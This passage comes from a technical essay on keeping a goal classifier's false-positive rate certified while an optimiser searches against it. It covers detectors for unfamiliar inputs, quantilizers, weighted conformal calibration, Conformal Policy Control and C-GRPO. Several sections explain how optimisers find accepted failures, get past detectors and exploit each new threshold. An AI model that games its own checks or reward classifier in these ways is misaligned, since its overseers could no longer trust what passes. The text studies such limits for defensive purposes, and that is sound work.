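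Looking at the whole batch helps because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten letters. They found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each example, slightly changing one pixel each time. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without seeing the test data, had an error rate of 77% on this set. A simple version of the new method trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstained on those that clearly came from the test set. It kept both errors and abstentions low.

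This guarantee is more useful to a company that filters millions of images than to a designer whose system will build one thing. An ε of 10% allows up to 6,800 errors in a batch of 68,000, and any of them could be an accepted failure. The algorithm can detect many similar mistakes submitted together, but an optimiser needs only one accepted failure.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Designers often use a separate out-of-distribution detector, which learns what familiar inputs look like and flags the rest. For a goal classifier, the familiar inputs could be the known successes. The detector has to reject unfamiliar inputs without being trained on any, and theorists have studied when this is possible.

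Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a necessary condition for learnability and used it to prove several impossibility theorems. They note that the theorems' assumptions may not hold in some practical settings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and identified which further assumptions help.

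| Assumption | Can a detector learn from enough data? | Can the designer fix the amount of data in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | no | no |
| A gap of known width separates them | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one group's density changes smoothly | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
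| No overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | no, with two or more features | no |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | yes | no |

Their main method accepts an input only if it would be familiar under every possibility consistent with the examples, so it never accepts an unfamiliar one. If a gap wider than τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, this means accepting whatever lies within τ of a known example. This rule needs a lot of data. Suppose each of ten features ranges over a distance of 10τ, and the distance between two burritos is their largest difference in any one feature. Each example then covers a fifth of the range of each feature, so covering the whole region takes at least 5^10 examples, or nearly ten million. The gap is also a doubtful assumption for poison, because a deadly burrito may differ from a safe one by a few milligrams of it.

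Other detectors estimate the density of familiar inputs and flag any input where that density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this method can fail even if the estimate is exact. Density, like the size of a minimum-volume set, depends on how the designer describes the inputs. Stretching part of a feature's scale lowers the density there without changing any object. They also prove that a suitable change of description can give the inputs almost any ranking by density. With two or more features, a change can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

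They illustrate the problem with an image of mostly black pixels, a few white ones and a few in a particular dark grey. The white pixels are all nearly the same colour, while the black ones vary more, so the two groups have the same density. A density test therefore accepts both and flags only the grey, although people see the white pixels as the anomalies and can hardly tell the grey from black. Earlier studies had found a similar failure in real detectors, where models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles did not flag images of house numbers as unfamiliar.

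A density ratio avoids this problem, because a change of description affects both densities equally. But the designer then has to guess a background distribution for unfamiliar inputs, and the detector may miss anomalies to which that distribution assigns low probability.

Garov and Chaudhuri say that current detectors work reasonably well on benchmarks despite these theorems. They suggest that real data may have convenient properties, such as a gap between the groups, and that benchmark inputs are average cases, not the worst ones. An optimiser looks for the worst cases, so a good benchmark result is weak evidence of how a detector will perform against one. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study by Carlini and Wagner, who examined ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples and found ways past all of them.

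A detector is also a classifier with false positives, and an optimiser can search for outcomes that pass both tests. Suppose the goal classifier accepts 5% of failures and the detector independently passes 5% of those. The combined false-positive rate is 0.25%, so someone drawing failures at random needs 1,197 draws for a 95% chance that at least one is accepted, compared with 59 for the goal classifier alone. Fewer draws are needed if the two models learned from the same successes and share some of their mistakes.

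## Limiting the optimiser and recalibrating for its proposals

A detector gives the optimiser one more test to pass. A designer can instead restrict what the optimiser proposes, or measure how its proposals have changed and adjust the threshold to match. Both approaches use the density-ratio bound. If the false-positive rate is at most α on the calibration data, and no failure becomes more than M times as probable as it was there, the rate stays at most Mα.

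### Choosing at random from the best plans

In 2016 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the quantilizer, a system that fixes M in advance. It starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those a human cook might make, ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1%, it can draw 1,000 plans, keep the ten with the highest scores and pick one of them at random.

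No plan becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the trusted distribution. The average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted average, for any measure of harm that is never negative. Suppose the goal classifier has a false-positive rate of at most α = 0.001 on failures from the trusted distribution. At most one trusted plan in 1,000 is then a failure that the classifier accepts. With q = 0.01, the probability that the quantilizer picks such a plan is at most:

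α/q = 0.001/0.01 = 10%

The true probability can be this high. The 100,000 trusted plans may include 100 failures that the classifier accepts. If all 100 are among the 1,000 highest-scoring plans, the quantilizer picks one of them 10% of the time. This could easily happen if the plans are ranked by the classifier's own score, because the classifier accepts the failures to which it gives high scores.

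The limit also applies to harms that nobody has thought of. If one in a million plans from the trusted distribution contains a poison that no inspector can detect, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. The designer doesn't have to name the poison or label any examples of it. This limit is closer than the classifier's α to what Yudkowsky wanted from a conservative concept, but it depends on the trusted distribution rarely producing the poison.

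A similar limit, with n in place of 1/q, applies to any system that picks one of n trusted draws, because the system can only pick an outcome that appears among the draws. Taking the best of 100 draws, for example, can make a plan at most 100 times as probable, whereas reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

The limit has to apply to whole plans. If a system chooses each of ten steps separately from the best 1% of options, the resulting plan can become 100^10, or 10^20, times as probable as before, which makes the bound uninformative.

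### Giving calibration failures different weights

If the designer knows how the optimiser's failures differ from the calibration failures, they can still use the calibration data to find the right threshold. They weight each calibration failure x by the density ratio q(x)/p0(x). To estimate the false-positive rate under Q, they then add up the weights of the accepted failures and divide by the total number of calibration failures.

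In the four-kitchen example, suppose a system doubles the share of its bad burritos that come from North and East, the two kitchens the classifier accepts. Each calibration failure from those kitchens gets a weight of 2, and each of the others a weight of 0.95. About 50 of 1,000 calibration failures come from North and East, so the estimated rate is 50 × 2/1,000 = 10%, which is correct. The designer can then raise the threshold until the weighted rate, plus a margin for sampling error, is at most α.

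*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) is about the size of that margin. Suppose one kind of failure makes up 0.05% of the calibration data but about 1% of what the optimiser produces, which gives it a weight of 21. The simplest response is to run the umbrella algorithm with a cap of α/21. For an α of 5%, this cap is 0.24%, and certifying it with 95% confidence takes 1,257 failures instead of 59. Another method keeps each calibration failure with a probability proportional to its weight. The failures it keeps follow Q, but it keeps only about one in 21.

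With both methods, the largest weight determines how much of the calibration set's value is lost, even though that weight applies to only 1% of the optimiser's failures. Pournaderi proves that with a weighted threshold, the loss depends mostly on a smaller number, the average weight over the 5% of the optimiser's failures with the highest weights. Here that average is 5.2, so the calibration set loses about four-fifths of its value instead of 95%. The advantage appears only with plenty of data. If the designer knows only that no weight exceeds 4, and sets α and δ to 5%, Pournaderi's bound becomes useful at about 1,100 calibration points, while the umbrella algorithm with a cap of α/4 needs only 239.

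No weighting can account for a kind of failure that never occurs in the calibration distribution. The method also assumes that the same outcome would get the same label in both settings and that the designer knows the ratios. Knowing the ratios is realistic for a language model but not for a kitchen.

When the ratios are unknown, Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, learn the weights from unlabelled examples of the new distribution. They can compute the score each example would have under every possible label, and the true score must lie between the lowest and highest of these. They choose weights that minimise an upper bound on the resulting error. As they point out, no method can guarantee the intended rate under an arbitrary shift.

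Their bound also averages the error over every cap from 0% to 100%, which is a poor measure for a designer who cares about a very strict cap. The false-positive rate can only rise as the cap is loosened, so a high rate at a strict cap persists at looser caps, but it may still add little to the average. For example, the average error can be half a percentage point when the true rate at a cap of 0.1% is about 10%.

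### Proposals that depend on the data

Ordinary weighting assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the particular calibration data. An optimiser usually breaks this assumption. Suppose a designer tests 100 burritos, trains a model on the results and makes the recipe that the model rates highest. Testing a different 100 burritos would have produced different errors in the model and probably a different recipe. Statisticians call this kind of dependence "feedback covariate shift".

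Fannjiang and colleagues described the problem for a single round of design in 2022, and Prinster, Stanton, Liu and Saria extended the solution to many rounds in 2024. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. The solution weights each observation by how probable the whole data set would have been if that observation had come last, given that each proposal depends on the earlier results. Calculating the weights exactly requires a sum over every possible order of the observations. Twenty observations have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so practical methods approximate the weights.

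These earlier methods give valid error rates for a policy already chosen. The rates are no longer valid if the designer uses them to choose the policy, because the choice favours policies whose risk happens to look lower in the data than it is. The umbrella algorithm has the same problem when a designer calibrates twenty models on the same failures and keeps one.

### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues make the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their method requires a safe policy, π0, whose true risk is already at most α. Risk here means the average loss over all of a policy's actions. A designer of a goal classifier could set the loss to 1 when the policy produces a failure that the classifier accepts and to 0 otherwise. The method has five steps:

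1. Run the safe policy, label the loss of each action, and split the results into training and calibration data.
2. Train an optimised policy, π1, on the training data by any method.
3. For a cap β, define a constrained policy that chooses each action x with probability proportional to the smaller of π1(x) and β × π0(x).
4. Start with a very small β and estimate the constrained policy's risk from the weighted calibration data, including one imaginary action with the largest weight and the worst possible loss. Increase β until the estimate exceeds α, and keep the last value before that.
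5. Draw actions from π1 and accept each with probability min(1, β × π0(x)/π1(x)). Use the first one accepted.

The last step, called rejection sampling, produces the constrained policy without retraining. This policy matches the safe policy when β is very small and the optimised policy when β is very large. The search for β starts with small values because risk may rise and then fall as β increases, and a large β that looks safe by luck should not count if a smaller one has already failed.

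Suppose the safe policy uses a familiar recipe 99% of the time and a new one 1% of the time. The optimised policy uses the new recipe 90% of the time. The familiar recipe never fails, the new one fails 20% of the time, and α is 10%. With perfect knowledge, the designer would set β to 10. Of every 100 proposals, rejection sampling would then keep all ten familiar burritos and about ten of the 90 new ones, for a failure rate of exactly 10%. (The new recipe becomes 50 times as common as under the safe policy, not ten times, because the rejected proposals no longer count.)

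With real data the designer has to be more cautious. A thousand burritos from the safe policy include about ten made with the new recipe, of which about two fail. At β = 10, those ten and the imaginary failure each have a weight of 50, which brings the estimated risk to 14%. The method therefore stops at a β of about 5.3. At that value, the new recipe's share falls from 50% to 34%, the true risk is 6.9%, and rejection sampling discards 85% of proposals.

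Prinster and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and B, the average loss of the constrained policy is at most:

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

ε measures the average relative change in β when one calibration observation replaces another. In the burrito example, a third failure among the ten new burritos would lower β from 5.3 to 3.4, so the cap depends on a few observations. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration draws, as in conformal prediction. The proof covers the exact weights, but the working version treats all past data as draws from one mixture of past policies and estimates the largest weight from a sample.

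### Results in medicine, data selection and sequence design

The first of three main experiments in *Conformal Policy Control* tests the search procedure without a changing policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered 4,851 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The method sets a confidence threshold and removes the claims below it, to limit the share of remaining claims that are false. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, each on 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims stayed at or below every limit, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two earlier methods, often many more. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims as true or false, by comparing them with reference answers. If it missed some of its own mistakes, the real share of false claims was higher than the measured one.

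In the second experiment, a model selected which records to learn from in data on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It started with 48 records and added ten, one at a time. The model favoured records for which its predictions were uncertain, and this led it towards unusual records, which the researchers had marked as likely to be infeasible. Conformal Policy Control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target of 20% while the model's prediction error fell. On some data sets, the error ended up lower than without the constraint.

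The third experiment resembles protein design and is the closest to a goal classifier under heavy optimisation. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols and learned from a program's scores over several rounds. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible. The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80% without the constraint on the model, but stayed under the chosen limit with it. Limits above 60% also gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

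A supplementary test compared Conformal Policy Control with a standard optimiser that tries to learn a constraint as it runs. The limit was set at 40%. At all three optimiser settings tested, the standard method alone exceeded the limit, while Conformal Policy Control stayed well below it with similar or better rewards.

These results show that the method can keep the failure rate at a chosen level under pressure from an optimiser. But the rates that helped performance are far too high for dangerous failures. A 60% failure rate is tolerable for infeasible sequences because each one wastes only one evaluation. None of the policy experiments tested a rate near 0.1%.

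### What the safe policy has to provide

Prinster and colleagues call the requirement for a safe policy weak, because any baseline with acceptable risk will do. This is fair when α is 20%, but much less so when α is 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low takes roughly 3,000 labelled actions, about the same as the number of failures the umbrella algorithm needs. The safe policy must also try new things occasionally. A recipe it uses one time in a million will almost never appear in the calibration data, so the method has little evidence for allowing it.

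The designer must be able to compute the probability that each policy assigns to an action. The environment must also stay the same, because the calculation accounts only for shifts caused by the change in policy. If a supplier starts delivering contaminated lettuce, the familiar recipe becomes dangerous even though the ratios between the policies' probabilities have not changed.

Labels matter as much here as they did for the umbrella algorithm. A poison that the labeller cannot detect has a recorded loss of zero, so calibration may select a β that allows a lot of it. The ratio cap still gives some protection. In the burrito example, any given burrito is at most about 35 times as probable under the final policy as under the safe policy, so a poison that the safe policy produces once in a million burritos would appear at most once in about 29,000.

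### When the failures themselves change

A designer who cannot compute ratios may still be able to collect a few of the optimiser's own failures. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) studies how to combine these with a larger set of old data. In the paper, the old setting is the source and the new one is the target. Earlier theory for this problem allowed the successes to change but assumed that the failures (class 0) stayed the same.

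Two classifiers can have the same false-positive rate on the source and very different rates on the target. Suppose the first accepts only the bad burritos from North and East, which together make up 5% of the source failures, and the second accepts only a third of those from South, which makes up 15%. Both then have a false-positive rate of 5% on the source. If all the new failures come from South, the first classifier accepts none of them and the second accepts 33%. A few labelled failures from the target can show which classifier is safer, which more source data cannot do.

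The procedure starts with the classifiers that appear to meet the cap on the target failures and miss nearly as few target successes as possible. With little target data, some of these have a true false-positive rate well above α. From the whole starting set, the procedure keeps the classifiers with the lowest false-positive rates on the source, even if those rates are above α. It then uses source successes to reduce misses, as long as the source and target data agree on a good classifier. If the source is uninformative, the result is about as good as using target data alone.

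Kalan and colleagues use a looser cap, which lets the false-positive rate exceed α by an amount on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of target failures. With 100 target failures, the excess is 10 percentage points times a constant. Related source data can reduce the excess, but the designer usually can't tell in advance how closely the source is related. If the designer needed a very strict cap and could collect enough target failures, running the umbrella algorithm on those alone would give a much firmer guarantee.

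### Recalibrating during training

An optimiser's failures change as it learns, so the designer has to keep recalibrating. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does this while training language models on mathematics, science and programming. The usual method, GRPO, samples a fixed number of answers to each question and rewards those that do better than the others. C-GRPO samples 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 answers. On questions with a definite answer, it stops sampling as soon as a calibrated test leaves only one answer plausible. Every 50 training steps, it recalibrates the test on the current model's new answers to 200 held-out questions.

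This required 49–70% fewer sampled answers than always sampling 32, with about the same accuracy. At any one sample size, the probability that the test selects a wrong answer is at most δ. The guarantee assumes the model stays fixed after calibration, but the next training step changes it.

Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. A run has five sample sizes and six calibrations, which gives 30 chances for an error. To keep the overall probability of an error at 10%, each threshold can have an error rate of only one in 300, which requires at least 299 calibration questions. Fayyazi and colleagues give this correction but did not use it in their experiments. Even without it, the measured coverage (how often the test kept the correct answer) was never more than 0.2 percentage points below its target.

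Coverage was lower on questions unlike those used for calibration. With thresholds calibrated on school mathematics, the test excluded the correct answer about 12% of the time on similar questions, as intended, but 30% of the time on graduate-level science questions.

Recalibration takes relatively little effort in C-GRPO because a program checks the new answers against known ones. The six calibrations used 38,400 sampled answers. They took 6.6% of the running time in an efficient set-up, but 36–47% in a short test of the released code. A burrito designer would need people or a laboratory to label new failures at every recalibration. The model in C-GRPO also gets no reward for fooling the calibrated test, since its reward comes from the separate answer checker. An optimiser rewarded by a goal classifier, however, has an incentive to exploit the latest threshold.

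### Why each certificate is one round behind

Suppose a designer calibrates on the failures from one round, and the optimiser then trains against the new threshold. The certificate covers the failures already collected, but not the ones this training will produce. In the table, the scores of successes follow N(2,1), those of failures start as N(0,1), and each round of training raises the failures' scores by one standard deviation. The designer sets each threshold to give a false-positive rate (α) of exactly 5% on the failures used for calibration.

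| Calibration | Threshold | Rate on the failures used | Rate on the next round's failures | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.645 | 5% | 26% | 36% |
| Second | 2.645 | 5% | 26% | 74% |
| Third | 3.645 | 5% | 26% | 95% |

Every calibration succeeds, yet the false-positive rate in use is always 26%, and the classifier soon rejects nearly everything. If each shift were half the size of the previous one, the rate in use would approach 5%, but the threshold would approach 3.645, where the classifier misses 95% of successes. The rounds can therefore converge without producing a useful classifier.

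Retraining the classifier on the newly found failures, as some of the robot experiments did, can avoid this by lowering those failures' scores instead of raising the threshold. Whether it works depends on how many kinds of error the classifier has. If there are 20 and each round permanently removes one, the process ends after 20 rounds. If every repair creates a new error, as may happen with neural networks and adversarial examples, the process might never end. It can also end because making real burritos turns out to be the easiest way for the optimiser to pass. Fayyazi and colleagues prove only that the amount of sampling C-GRPO needs doesn't rise if the model keeps improving at every sample size, and they call this an idealised tendency.

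A designer can certify the next round in advance by limiting how far the optimiser may move between rounds. If no kind of failure can become more than twice as common among the optimiser's failures from one round to the next, calibrating at α/2 keeps the next round's false-positive rate below α. With α at 5%, the designer needs 119 new labelled failures per round instead of 59. Over ten rounds the optimiser can still make some kinds of failure 1,024 times as common as at the start, but the designer examines new examples after each doubling. The designer needs 210 failures per round, or 2,100 in total, to keep the probability of any wrong certificate below 5% across all ten rounds.

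The other option is to stop training the policy, collect new failures from it and calibrate the classifier on those. The certificate then applies to the policy's later proposals. It covers one proposal at a time, so a system that resubmits until something passes would need a certificate for the whole search.

### What a tighter cap gives up

A cap on the density ratio limits the probability of good outcomes as strictly as that of bad ones. If one trusted plan in 10,000 is excellent, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks an excellent plan at most 1% of the time, however well it ranks the plans.

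The earlier example, with a million candidates of which 100 are real successes, shows the trade-off. Suppose also that the source produces an undetectable poison once in a million candidates, and that poisoned candidates always score highest.

| How the system chooses | Chance of a real success | Highest chance of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the top 10% | 0.08% | 1 in 100,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | 0.37% | 1 in 10,000 |
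| At random from the top 0.1% | 1.4% | 1 in 1,000 |
| At random from the top 0.01% | 4.2% | 1 in 100 |
| The highest score of all | about 20%, if there is no poison | 63% |

From the first row to the fourth, the chance of success rises about 55-fold and the possible chance of poison rises 1,000-fold. A designer who fears the poison would choose a high q and accept that the system nearly always fails. That is tolerable only if someone can recognise the failures and discard them with little effort.

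A better source of candidates improves this trade-off much more than a looser cap does. If 10% of the candidates were successes, choosing at random from the top 10% would give a real success 61% of the time, and the chance of poison would still be at most 1 in 100,000. A system trained to imitate good cooks could provide such a source, but its developers would have to check that the imitation had not made poison more common.
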